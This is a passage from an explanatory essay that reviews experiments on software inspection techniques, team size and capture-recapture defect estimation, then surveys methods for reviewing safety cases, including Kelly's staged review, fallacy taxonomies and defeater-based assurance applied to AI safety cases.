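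The experiment had only six teams, so one or two unusual teams could move these averages a lot. The researchers left two participants out of the published figures because their results were very different from everyone else's, but say including them leads to the same conclusions. The label "practitioners" may also overstate the group's expertise. Half had two years or less of programming experience, and none had taken part in an inspection before.

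### The same requirements documents in Brazil

In *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004) compared reading with a checklist to reading from the perspective of a user, designer or tester. They reused the cash machine and parking garage documents from the NASA experiment, but replaced NASA's usual method with the checklist. They ran the comparison twice, at two Brazilian universities, with 18 undergraduates each time. Each student read one document with the checklist and later read the other from one of the three perspectives.

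Across both groups, students found an average of 11.7% of the defects with the checklist and 13.8% with perspectives, but the difference was not significant. Simulated teams also did not do significantly better with perspectives at either university.

Perspective readers found more defects per hour, 3.9 against 3.0. The difference was significant when the researchers combined the two groups, but not in either group alone. The paper makes many comparisons, so it's hard to know how seriously to take this one positive result.

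The choice of document mattered more than the choice of technique. Students found 15.2% of the defects in the parking garage document and 10.4% of those in the cash machine document, a significant difference. For the parking garage document, the better technique also differed between universities. When Fabbri and colleagues pooled the defects that nine students found in it, students at the first university had found 20 of 32 with the checklist and 14 with perspectives. At the second university, these numbers were reversed.

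### What the Osaka scores count

In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues report similar average detection rates for the two methods. In December 2001, 59 third-year students at Osaka University inspected UML diagrams for either a seminar-booking system or a hospital system, each with 15 planted defects. The 21 students using checklists detected an average of 70% of the defects, and the 38 using perspective-based reading detected 69%.

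The rest of the data is inconsistent with a tie. Checklist readers spent an average of 63 minutes, or 6.2 minutes per defect, which implies about 10 defects each. Perspective readers spent an average of 51 minutes, or 10.2 minutes per defect, which implies about 5 of the 15 defects each, or 33% rather than 69%.

The likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. Checklist readers inspected every diagram, but perspective readers received only the diagrams relevant to their role. If Sabaliauskaite and colleagues scored each perspective reader only on the defects in those diagrams, 5 out of about 7 would give the published figure. Their statistics for perspective readers also include 77.8%, which is 7 out of 9 but doesn't match any whole number out of 15. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic and conflicts with the paper's definition of the detection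 rate as a share of all the planted defects, but the numbers are hard to reconcile any other way.

On this interpretation, the students were about equally good at finding defects in whatever they read, but the perspective readers had much less to read. Combining them into teams didn't make up the difference. The researchers listed every possible three-person team and compared groups of checklist teams with groups of perspective teams. Checklist groups did better in about 98% of the comparisons for the seminar system and in nearly all of them for the hospital. The billions of comparisons all reuse the same 59 students, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

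The way the researchers divided the diagrams probably explains most of this result. Four defects were in diagrams that only the user perspective covered, and three were in diagrams that only the implementer perspective covered, so a perspective team had only one reader who could find each of these seven defects. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of finding any defect in the diagrams they read, a perspective team will find 70% of the seven on average, while a team of three checklist readers will find 97%.

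So the Osaka experiment is good evidence against giving each reader a separate part of the document. It is weaker evidence about perspectives themselves, because a team could give every reader all of the diagrams and still assign roles. The perspective teams also spent less time reading, about 154 minutes per team compared with 189, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap.

### Why the results disagree

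| Study | Readers and document | Result | Order of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laitenberger and colleagues, at Bosch | 60 professionals, code | Perspective teams ahead by 9 to 15 points | Both orders |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, on UML | 18 practitioners, design | Teams found 58% with perspectives, 43% with checklists | Both orders |
| Fabbri and colleagues | 36 students, requirements | Individuals found 14% with perspectives, 12% with checklists | Checklist always first |
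| Sabaliauskaite and colleagues | 59 students, design | Checklist teams ahead | One technique per student |

The checklists may have been weak, which would make any rival method look good. At Bosch, the researchers took their questions from published checklists and books on the C language. Fagan advised using the company's own errors, which Bosch had analysed. The researchers who wrote the UML checklist for practitioners started from scratch because they couldn't find an existing one. A checklist based on a few years of the company's own errors might well have done better.

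Yet the Osaka checklist was not obviously better than the other two. All three paired places to look with questions to ask there, and all three fitted on about a page, with 27, 18 and 20 questions. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues wrote theirs with the known weaknesses of checklists in mind, and perhaps its questions suited their planted defects better, but nobody can tell from the published results. The Bosch scenarios were as generic as the checklist, so tailoring could have improved either one.

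Unequal training could explain the early successes against ad hoc reading, since one group may have learned something new while the other carried on as usual. It doesn't explain the disagreement over checklists, because the researchers at Bosch, in the UML study and in Brazil taught everyone both techniques, and each group in Osaka received its own short explanation.

The order of the techniques is a more serious problem in Brazil, where everyone used the checklist first. Practice would then favour perspectives, which came second, while fatigue or boredom would favour the checklist. This order was reasonable, because Basili and colleagues had warned that people who learn a strict procedure can't completely stop using it when they return to a looser one. But fixed order cannot have produced the positive results at Bosch or in the UML study, where the researchers used both orders and found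 no sign that one technique had affected the next.

The worry about people testing their own method is harder to dismiss. Laitenberger co-wrote the NASA paper on perspective-based reading and both studies that found perspectives better than checklists. Forrest Shull, who ran the 1998 Maryland experiment, also worked on the NASA paper. Porter and Votta replicated their own result at Lucent, while three other groups mostly could not. An important exception is the Brazilian report, which Basili and Shull co-wrote and which found no significant advantage in detection.

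Bias isn't the only possible explanation for this pattern, because people who invent a technique probably teach it better and write better instructions for it. Fabbri and colleagues had difficulty assembling a consistent set of materials from the original experimenters, and they ran a pilot because so much of the knowledge about how to run the experiment was unwritten. The explanation may not matter much to an organisation that wants to adopt perspective-based reading, since a technique that works mainly when its inventors teach it is less useful than one that works from written instructions.

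Professionals might also benefit more than students. All four experiments with working developers favoured the scenario-based technique, at least for teams, while the experiments with students had mixed results. But the technique's creators ran all four, so it is almost impossible to tell whether the participants' experience or the creators' involvement explains the results. Evidence within the studies points against experience. In Maryland, the readers who clearly benefited were the less experienced ones. NASA's developers, as individuals, benefited least when they read documents from their own field. The Brazilian researchers saw no clear relation between experience and success with perspectives.

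### Individual scores and team scores

Some of the disagreement could come from comparing individuals in one study with teams in another. Laitenberger and colleagues use a simple model to show why individual and team results can differ. Suppose a checklist reader has a 50% chance of finding any given defect. Two readers working independently will then find, on average, 75% of the defects between them.

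Now suppose half of the defects suit one perspective and half suit the other, and each reader has an 80% chance of finding each defect that suits them and a 12% chance of finding each of the rest. Each reader alone finds 46% of the defects, fewer than a checklist reader. But both readers miss a given defect only 17.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.88), so the team finds about 82%. An experimenter would therefore conclude that perspectives did slight harm if they scored individuals, but helped if they scored teams.

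Specialising can also go wrong. If the chances are 60% and 10%, the team finds only 64%. A team can come out ahead even when its readers lose slightly more than they gain, as with 80% and 12%, but here each reader gains only 10 points on the suitable defects and loses 40 on the rest. In general, if *p* is a checklist reader's chance and *h* and *l* are a perspective reader's high and low chances, the perspective team does better when

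(1 − *h*)(1 − *l*) < (1 − *p*)².

In the case where the team finds 64% of the defects, the readers rarely find the same one, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the technique is working. That depends on how the gain on the suitable defects compares with the loss on the rest.

Regnell and colleagues tested whether readers who take different perspectives find different defects. They gave 30 students in Lund the cash machine or parking garage document and assigned ten students to each of three perspectives. On average, a student found about 24% of the known defects, and no perspective was significantly better than another. The students also tended to find the same defects whichever perspective they took. In each document, the students found 24 defects in total, and all three groups found 10 of those.

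The experiment had only five students for each combination of perspective and document, so it could have missed a modest difference. But if students barely specialised with these two documents, there is little reason under the model to expect perspective teams to beat checklist teams on them, and in Brazil they did not. The analyst and the tester at Bosch had quite different tasks and may have specialised more, but this is a guess, because Laitenberger and colleagues did not publish a comparison of which defects each role found.

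The model doesn't explain every result. In the UML study and at Bosch, the researchers scored only teams, as the theory recommends, so we don't know how individuals did. In Brazil, neither individuals nor simulated teams improved significantly.

### What the experiments support

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite two results that favor checklists. In a comparison by Wohlin and colleagues of 31 data sets, 21 from requirements and 10 from code, checklists were more effective than either ad hoc or perspective-based reading. In an experiment on object-oriented code, a checklist performed best. But averaging results across experiments is difficult. Individuals found around 12% of the known defects in one experiment discussed here and 70% in another, so differences in raw detection rates between experiments may mostly reflect which documents were easier.

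Even the list of known defects can differ between studies. The researchers in Lund counted 29 defects in the cash machine document and the Brazilians counted 37, so a reader who found eight of them would score 28% in Lund and 22% in Brazil. When a reader found a genuine defect that wasn't on the list, the researchers at Bosch added it and rescored everyone. The Lund researchers kept their original list and counted anything else as a false positive, though they admitted that a few of these might be real.

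This makes comparisons within a single experiment much more trustworthy than comparisons between experiments. Comparisons within experiments give reasonably good evidence that some procedure is better than no guidance when the readers are not experts and the document is unfamiliar. The evidence that checklists are better than ad hoc reading is surprisingly weak, since the experiments at Maryland, Bari and Lucent that compared the two found no significant advantage.

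For teams, the evidence slightly favours perspectives over checklists, provided that the roles really differ and more than one person still reads each part. The Bosch study is the strongest evidence because it was large, used professional readers and produced consistent results in three runs. An independent replication with a checklist built from the company's own defects could easily change this conclusion. Until then, an advantage of 10 or 15 percentage points looks possible under good conditions, but no advantage looks about as likely when people simply pick up the materials and use them.

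The reader may matter more than the technique. Laitenberger and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced developers with similar backgrounds differed in performance by factors of 4 to 25. In the first Brazilian group, two students used checklists; one found none of the defects in the cash machine document, and the other found 31% of those in the parking garage document. The average difference between the techniques was about two percentage points.

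## How many readers does a review need, and how can it estimate what it missed?

Several people reading separately find many more defects than one person does, but each extra reader finds fewer new defects than the one before. Readers also miss the same defects more often than they would if their misses were independent. A review leader can estimate how many defects nobody found by comparing the readers' lists. On software documents, these estimates tend to be too low, and they aren't much use with fewer than four readers.

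### From one reader to a team

Suppose three readers work independently and each has a 40% chance of finding any given defect. All three miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the team finds it with probability 0.784. If the readers' chances are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₜ, the team's chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₜ).

| Readers, each with a 40% chance | Defects the team finds | Gain from the last reader |
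|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points |
| 5 | 92% | 5 points |
| 6 | 95% | 3 points |

*The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) uses this formula to show that extra readers help most when each one finds few defects. If each reader has a 10% chance of finding a given defect, going from two readers to four raises the share of defects the team finds from 19% to 34%. With a 90% chance, two readers already find 99%.

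### Defects in nobody's area

The earlier example of two specialised readers assumed that every defect fell within one reader's area, but real documents also contain defects outside everyone's area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three readers take different roles, and that each has a 70% chance of finding a defect in their own area and a 20% chance of finding any other. The team finds a defect in one reader's area with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.808, slightly better than the 0.784 for three general readers. But it finds a defect outside all three areas with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, much worse than the general readers.

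If *s* is the share of defects that fall in someone's area, dividing the work pays only when

0.808*s* + 0.488(1 − *s*) > 0.784,

which means that *s* has to exceed 92.5%. So whoever chooses the roles should worry mostly about what the roles leave out. One approach is to list the ways in which the document's conclusion could be wrong and check that each belongs to somebody.

The 92.5% figure is sensitive to how carefully specialists read outside their own areas. If their chance of finding a defect there rises from 20% to 25%, the roles need to cover only about 81% of defects. So it seems worth telling specialists to write down anything odd they notice, even if it is outside their area.

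### Nine teams on one document

In N-fold inspection, several teams inspect the same document separately and a moderator combines their lists of faults. Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) tried this in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, with nine teams and a requirements document containing planted faults. According to Boodoo and colleagues, the teams had three students each. Each team found 35% of the faults on average, and the nine together found 78%.

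That is a big improvement, but nine independent teams should have found 1 − 0.65⁹, or 98%. The nine real teams did about as well as three and a half independent ones. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) suggests that the students missed the same things because they had almost the same training and used the same method.

Differences between the faults could also produce this result. Suppose 22% of the faults were impossible for any of these teams to find, and each team had a 45% chance of finding each of the others. An average team would then find 35% of the faults and nine teams together would find 78%, as in the experiment. A tenth similar team would find almost nothing new, but one with a different method or different knowledge might still help.

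The 2025 paper tested this idea with 23 engineering students at Ohio State University. Some used a checklist, while others built a model of the requirements and checked how it behaved in software-generated scenarios. The researchers then combined the students' individual defect lists to simulate teams. On medium-sized documents, teams of four missed 32% of the defects when everyone used the checklist and 15% when everyone built a model. Teams with two readers of each kind missed 4%.

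Pairs of checklist readers missed 50% of the defects and pairs of model readers missed 26%, so the combined teams would have missed about 13% if the two methods' misses were unrelated. The combined teams missed fewer than that. The methods seem to have complemented each other, since the model readers were better at spotting missing and superfluous requirements and the checklist readers were better at spotting incorrect ones.

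Mixing computer scientists with electrical engineers made no significant difference. But the reviewers were all undergraduates who had just taken the same training and were checking against the same reference document. A statistician and a biologist reviewing a report on biological weapons would differ far more, so I wouldn't conclude from this that mixing professions is useless.

### Estimating what everyone missed

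Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and counting the marks in a second catch. Reviewers can do the same with two lists of defects, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose reader A finds 12 defects and reader B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. B found half of A's defects, so B probably found about half of all the defects, which puts the total at 20. In symbols, the estimate is

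*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reader found and *m* is the number they share. Together they found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain.

That estimate of 4 is very rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 16 to 25 for the total, so the readers may have missed anywhere from zero to nine defects. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer such ranges to single estimates because ranges carry more information.

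The range also depends on the method's assumptions, chiefly that every defect is equally easy to find and that the readers work independently. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) also lists equal skill as an assumption, but the two-reader formula doesn't strictly need it. If the readers have chances *p* and *q* of finding each of *N* defects, on average they find *pN* and *qN* defects, with *pqN* in common. The formula multiplies the two readers' counts and divides by the number in common, so *p* and *q* cancel.

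The estimate is too low when some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose two readers each have a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and a 20% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. On average, each reader finds 11 defects, and they have 8.5 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 14, which suggests that the readers missed less than one defect, but they actually missed 6 or 7.

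Giving readers different roles can make the estimate too high, because they look for different things and so find fewer of the same defects. Suppose 10 of the 20 defects suit A's role and 10 suit B's, and each reader has an 80% chance of finding each defect that suits their role and a 20% chance of finding each of the others. On average, each reader then finds 10 defects, but they have only 3.2 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 31 defects instead of 20. *PBR vs. checklist* (2006) reports an experiment in which teams using perspectives overlapped less than teams using checklists.

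False positives also raise the estimate, because two readers rarely make the same mistake. If A and B each add three false positives to their lists, the estimate rises from 20 to 32.5. This is a problem for safety documents, which have no answer key showing which objections are valid.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on defect lists that NASA professionals had made in an earlier experiment, where the documents' defects were already known. The estimates were mostly too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough to use, and with three, the best had a median error above 27%. With four or more, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%, though individual estimates varied a lot. All the readers had read ad hoc, so the test doesn't cover reviews that give readers different roles.

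Briand and colleagues used the lower of the two published defect counts for the cash machine document. If that count was too low, the estimates were even further below the real total.

Attempts to correct the bias have had mixed success. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates by grouping defects and applying a factor based on experience, but Briand and colleagues note that the test document contained spelling and grammar errors instead of software defects. Another correction adjusts the estimate by its error in past inspections. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports theoretical limits to this approach, which the data confirmed.

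For a safety document, the estimate is probably most useful as a warning. If four people read the whole document in similar ways and still raise mostly different valid objections, they have probably missed many defects. If their objections mostly overlap, that is weaker evidence that they missed few, because they may all have found the same easy defects. The estimate also excludes defects that can't be seen in the document if that is all the readers are given.

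### What meetings are good for

Lawrence Votta studied 20 design inspections at AT&T and found that, contrary to Fagan's expectation, only about 5% of the defects first came up at the meeting, according to *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues. In a later AT&T study of more than 100 code inspections, an average of 33% of the defects first came up at the meeting. Many of those meetings produced nothing new, while some produced as many as 80% of the defects.

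Developers' habits may explain some of this difference. Some looked for defects while reading alone, but others read only to get familiar with the code and left the search for the meeting. Where the researchers had suitable notes, only 30% of the new finds came from a visible group discussion. The rest may have come from looking at the code again.

McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared a meeting with a second solo reading. They put 21 graduate students in teams of three and gave each team two sessions per document. Teams whose members read alone in both sessions found an average of 46% of the defects. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23%, and teams that prepared without recording defects and then met found 19%. These averages come from only 13 inspections, but Porter reports in a summary of his research at the University of Maryland that inspections without meetings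 also found more defects when he included 27 professionals. In a separate case study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, those without meetings did as well as those with meetings.

*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono, 1998) reports an independent experiment with 24 three-person groups. Meetings took significantly more effort and didn't find significantly more defects, but they significantly reduced false positives, and participants preferred them. Porter and Johnson reanalysed their two experiments in a common framework in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) and found strong similarities between the results.

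Meetings can also lose real defects. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* covers 31 teams, whose combined lists contained more defects before the meeting than after it. A defect was less likely to be lost if more readers had found it beforehand. The risk is therefore greater when readers have divided roles, because each is meant to find defects the others don't.

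A meeting may still be worth holding for a safety document, because a colleague can often point to the page that answers an objection. But a confident group could talk a reader out of a valid objection that only that reader understands. A sensible compromise is to keep every reader's original list of objections and require a written reason for dropping any of them.

### How many, and who?

Readers with the same training can perform very differently. In one team's results from the McCarthy experiment, three students who had attended the same lectures found 5, 6 and 2 of the 42 known defects in the same document. According to slides from the University of Maryland (2010), reviewers' expertise is the best explanation so far of how well inspections work, rather than the structure of the process.

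Very small teams are risky because readers differ in how many defects they find. Suppose three available readers have a 70%, 40% and 10% chance of finding any given defect. All three together find about 84% of the defects, but a team of two could find anywhere from 46% to 82%, depending on who is left out. Extra readers partly protect against choosing the wrong people. A review leader who knows which readers are good can use a smaller team, since two readers with a 60% chance each find 84% of the defects, more than three readers with a 40% chance each.

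Published advice on team size ranges from 2 to 12 people, and some of the studies behind it were too small to settle the matter. Boodoo and colleagues simulated an experiment comparing two-person teams with four-person teams. The experiment detected the real difference 58% of the time with five teams of each size and 96% of the time with ten. A small study that finds no benefit from extra readers is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

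They also combined the lists of 16 professionals who had read a software design with the same checklist, and calculated which team size saved the most money. The best size was larger when defects were expensive to find and fix later, and smaller when meetings were long. But two readers were far too few even when later costs were assumed to be modest.

The same reasoning favours larger teams for safety documents, because a missed defect could contribute to the release of a dangerous model. Three or four capable people who read the whole document separately seem a reasonable minimum, with further readers chosen for knowledge or methods the others lack. The six people who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case would be enough for a capture-recapture estimate, provided each kept a separate list.

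## How do reviewers look for flaws in a safety argument?

Safety engineers review safety cases in several ways: working through the argument in stages, looking for known fallacies, collecting specific doubts, or acting as an opponent who tries to defeat it. These methods are mostly sensible, but there is far less evidence on how well they work than there is for software inspection. In one small study, two readers of the same three safety cases found mostly different flaws.

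### Kelly's staged review

Tim Kelly, who developed Goal Structuring Notation at the University of York, published a four-step review process in 2007. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, adopts it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018) and adds an audit of the evidence. The steps go from easiest to hardest and each depends on the one before, so it can make sense to stop early. For example, an argument that seems weak may only be unclear, and the reviewer can't tell which until the author clarifies it.

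The reviewer begins by working out what the argument is. In a prose document, this means marking the claims, assumptions and evidence, perhaps with coloured highlighters, and then finding the links between them. SCSC recommends redrawing the argument as a diagram to test whether the reviewer understands it. Reviewers often have to do this "industrial archaeology", as SCSC calls it, before they can criticise anything. This step can reveal that a document contains no real argument, but not whether an argument is good. A helpful reviewer may also supply a missing link while redrawing the argument and then forget that it wasn't in the original.

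Next, the reviewer checks the argument's form, looking for claims without support, evidence that supports no claim, and circular reasoning. Software can do part of this work. The invented report about Model M passes this check because its diagram would have one claim with one piece of evidence beneath it, but passing is not evidence that the claim is true.

The third step is to ask whether the author has explained enough for anyone to judge the argument. A reviewer of the invented report would ask what "materially" means, how many attempts the model had at each task (D1), and why failing these tasks shows that M is no help to an attacker. These questions expose gaps in the explanation, but not whether the author has a good answer.

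The reviewer doesn't challenge the argument itself until the fourth step. Safety arguments are mostly inductive, so the reviewer has to judge whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion, and SCSC lists six things to consider.

| Attribute | Question | In the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the evidence cover the whole conclusion? | 40 tasks stand in for every kind of attack |
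| Dependency | Are separate lines of evidence really independent? | There is only one line |
| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose? | "Materially" could mean almost anything |
| Directness | Does the evidence address the claim itself? | The testers measured M alone, not a person with M's help (D5) |
| Relevance | Is the evidence about the right thing? | The claim covers later updates, the tests one snapshot (D6) |
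| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence matter? | Two more solved tasks would reach the threshold |

SCSC's example of a relevance problem, a claim about a new version of software that rests on tests of an old one, is almost the same as D6. The list is useful partly because it makes criticism specific, and an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument". But the reviewer still needs to know the subject, because someone who knows nothing about cyberattacks can't tell whether the 40 tasks cover the important kinds of attack.

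Finally, the reviewer audits the evidence. If the author claims that the hazard log shows every hazard closed, the reviewer checks the log. They also consider who produced the evidence, whether anyone competent checked it, and how many mistakes it contains, since each mistake is a reason to trust the rest less. Only the audit can uncover hidden defects, such as testers counting a model's refusals as failures, and it requires access to the underlying records.

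### Two readers, three safety cases

Kelly's process puts the work in a good order but gives reviewers limited help in thinking of criticisms. A catalogue of common fallacies might help more. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues compiled one in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), after two of them had independently read three industrial safety cases.

The first case concerned a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland's Opalinus Clay, and argued that this rock formation would be stable enough for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for managing European airspace as a single system. The readers knew at least the basics of fallacies but had no expertise in these industries, and chose cases that outsiders could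 follow. They read 22 pages of prose for the waste store, nine pages of diagrams for the EUROCONTROL plan and two pages of diagrams for the airspace study.

| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

Each number in the column for fallacies that both readers found is the sum of the readers' counts minus the published total. The table leaves out one fallacy that Reader A reported in the waste case, because the readers later agreed that the reasoning was fine.

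The two readers had only 8 of the 45 fallacies in common, or 18%. Repetition doesn't explain the low agreement. One inference appeared 15 times in the vertical separation case, and Reader B marked it every time while Reader A marked only the first few. Counting it once leaves 31 different fallacies, of which both readers found 5, or 16%. Each reader also complained twice about ambiguous or misleading language in the vertical separation case, and all four complaints were about different passages.

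The capture-recapture formula for two readers estimates 27 × 26 / 8, or about 88 fallacies in total, nearly twice as many as they found. This estimate isn't reliable with two readers, particularly as they had different backgrounds. Reader A knew more about logic and found a greater variety of fallacies. Still, the low overlap suggests that a third reader would have found fallacies that both missed.

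The study is weaker evidence that safety cases are full of bad reasoning, because the readers expected to find fallacies and decided between themselves which ones were real, without asking the people who wrote the cases. Two of the three cases were also preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments, so they did not conclude that the airspace or the waste store was unsafe.

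In the vertical separation case, about two-thirds of the fallacies involved irrelevant reasons or conclusions. For example, the case included four statements in support of the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Three of these only reported that various parts of the training had been specified, but even a fully specified training programme can teach the wrong things.

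Greenwell and colleagues built their taxonomy by combining five general catalogues of fallacies and dropping the fallacies they thought unlikely in a safety case, such as emotional appeals and deliberate deception. This left 33 fallacies in eight groups: circular reasoning, diversions, bad appeals (to authority or common practice, for instance), mathematical mistakes, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, missing evidence and misleading language. A reviewer first considers what sort of argument the author is making, then looks only at the groups that apply. If the author relies on statistics, the reviewer might check for an unrepresentative sample or false precision.

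One of the 33 is fallacious composition, inferring that a whole system has some property because its parts do. Both readers found it in the whole-airspace study. The study argued that the airspace would be safe because each region would be safe, without considering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft over from one region to the next. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model and a filter separately but never together.

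Another fallacy is arguing from ignorance, where an author treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. For example, an engineer might write that no other hazards exist because nobody knows of any. Greenwell and colleagues add that this reasoning is acceptable if somebody has searched thoroughly for counter-evidence and found none. Much of the evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability is that testers saw no sign of it, so whether the argument is fallacious depends on how hard they tried to find it.

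Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the taxonomy. They had not run these trials when they published the taxonomy, so the paper doesn't show whether it helps.

### Recording doubts and settling them

A reviewer can doubt a claim because of a fallacy, which is a fault in reasoning, or for reasons unrelated to logic. Some reviewers write down each specific doubt, called a defeater, and attach it to the part of the argument it threatens. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of attack. A reviewer can rebut a claim with evidence for the opposite conclusion, undercut it by challenging the step from the evidence to the claim, or undermine it by questioning whether the evidence is trustworthy.

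A reviewer could attack the invented report in all three ways. A police report of criminals using M to break into a company would be a rebuttal. D5, the point that M might still help a person, undercuts the argument. Transcripts showing that the testers counted refusals as failures would undermine the score. Each attack calls for a different reply, so the developer could dispute the police report, study people working with M, or rescore the tests.

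Reviewers need some restraint when undercutting an argument. SCSC gives the example of arguing that a driver is breaking the speed limit because he is doing 80 miles an hour. The premise could be true and the conclusion false if the car is on a private road. But someone can always think of another such exception, so a reviewer who demands an answer to every one is asking for a proof, which an inductive argument can't provide.

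Once someone has recorded a doubt, the author can refute it with evidence, change the system, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt as residual, which means it remains and the decision-maker should know about it. In an example from SCSC, the author claims to have identified every threat, and the reviewer finds one that isn't in the register. The author replies that this threat is unrealistic where the system will operate. The diagram keeps both the challenge and the reply, so a later reader can judge whether the reply was good enough.

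Some methods build the safety case around the search for flaws. In eliminative argumentation, developed by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, the author builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons why it might be false and eliminating them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether eliminating a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The answer probably depends on whether the reader already had the doubt. Suppose the developer retests M with web access and code-running tools, and it still solves 15% of the tasks. A reader who was already worried about the missing tools should become more confident, but one who had never thought of them may only return to their original level of confidence. The number of eliminated doubts doesn't mean much by itself, because an author can eliminate ten easy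 ones and overlook a serious one.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines a search for defeaters with stricter rules for the argument. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the author breaks a claim into smaller claims and adds a written side-claim, roughly Toulmin's warrant, that explains why the smaller claims are enough. If the smaller claims and the side-claim are all true, the main claim should follow logically, so any remaining doubt has to be about a particular claim or piece of evidence. Challengers then look for defeaters. If they confirm one, or can't settle it either way, the claim it targets counts as unsupported at best, and so does every claim that depends on it.

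The method also requires someone to assess and accept the risk from each residual doubt, which can be difficult for AI. Barrett and colleagues examine part of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber template, which relies on the developer detecting a new kind of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline within seven days. If there is doubt about whether monitoring would detect the attack quickly enough, judging the risk means estimating how much harm the attack would do in the meantime. That is hard to estimate because nobody can describe such attacks in advance, which is why the template uses monitoring.

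Barrett and colleagues also calculate how confident one would have to be in each component of this section of the template. All seven components have to hold. If they are independent and each holds with probability *p*, the probability that they all hold is *p*⁷. For this to reach 95%, *p* has to be about 99.3%. If *p* is 90%, the probability that all seven hold is about 48%.

Their second method adds up the doubts. If the components have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

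*P*(all hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)].

If seven components each have a 90% chance of holding, their chances of failure add up to 70%, so the chance that all seven hold is at least 30%. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but this one doesn't, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure. This method is therefore safer when one mistake could affect several components, as it easily could if the same team ran all the tests.

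A low result means that the argument offers little assurance, but the claim might still be true for other reasons. The inputs are also guesses, and few people can tell 99% confidence from 99.3%. The calculation is more useful as a warning that a long chain of steps can be weak overall even when each step is plausible.

### Where the doubts come from

A reviewer still has to think of the doubts. To help, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues collected such doubts, called defeaters, from two decades of publications in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). They found only six usable safety arguments, in ten papers, including some of their own work on small drones. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories, illustrated with drone examples.

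| Category | Example of a doubt about a drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | It receives a signal on the ground, so the author concludes that it will in the air |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Evidence validity | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
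| Adversaries | Someone jams the signal on purpose |
| Uncertainty | A phenomenon that nobody foresaw confuses the obstacle detector |

Gohar and colleagues reuse the terms of the 2006 fallacy study for their first category. A reviewer who checked only the logic would miss flaws in the other six. For example, a safety argument about a drone's battery could be logically valid and still fail because a strong wind drains it.

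The categories overlap, and the authors don't report how often each occurs, so a reviewer can't use the taxonomy to decide where to spend the most time. They also warn that relying on fixed categories may make people less creative about new problems. Because the sample is small and mostly unrelated to AI, the taxonomy is better for prompting ideas than for showing that a review is complete.

Barrett and colleagues wrote a 19-item checklist for arguments that an AI model can't do serious cyber harm. The items fall into four groups: fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. Each item comes with a question and an example. The item on equivocation is about whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, and its example is a safety case that uses "uplift" more strictly in its main claims than in the claims supporting them. The item on circularity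 covers an evaluation designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability it is meant to test for.

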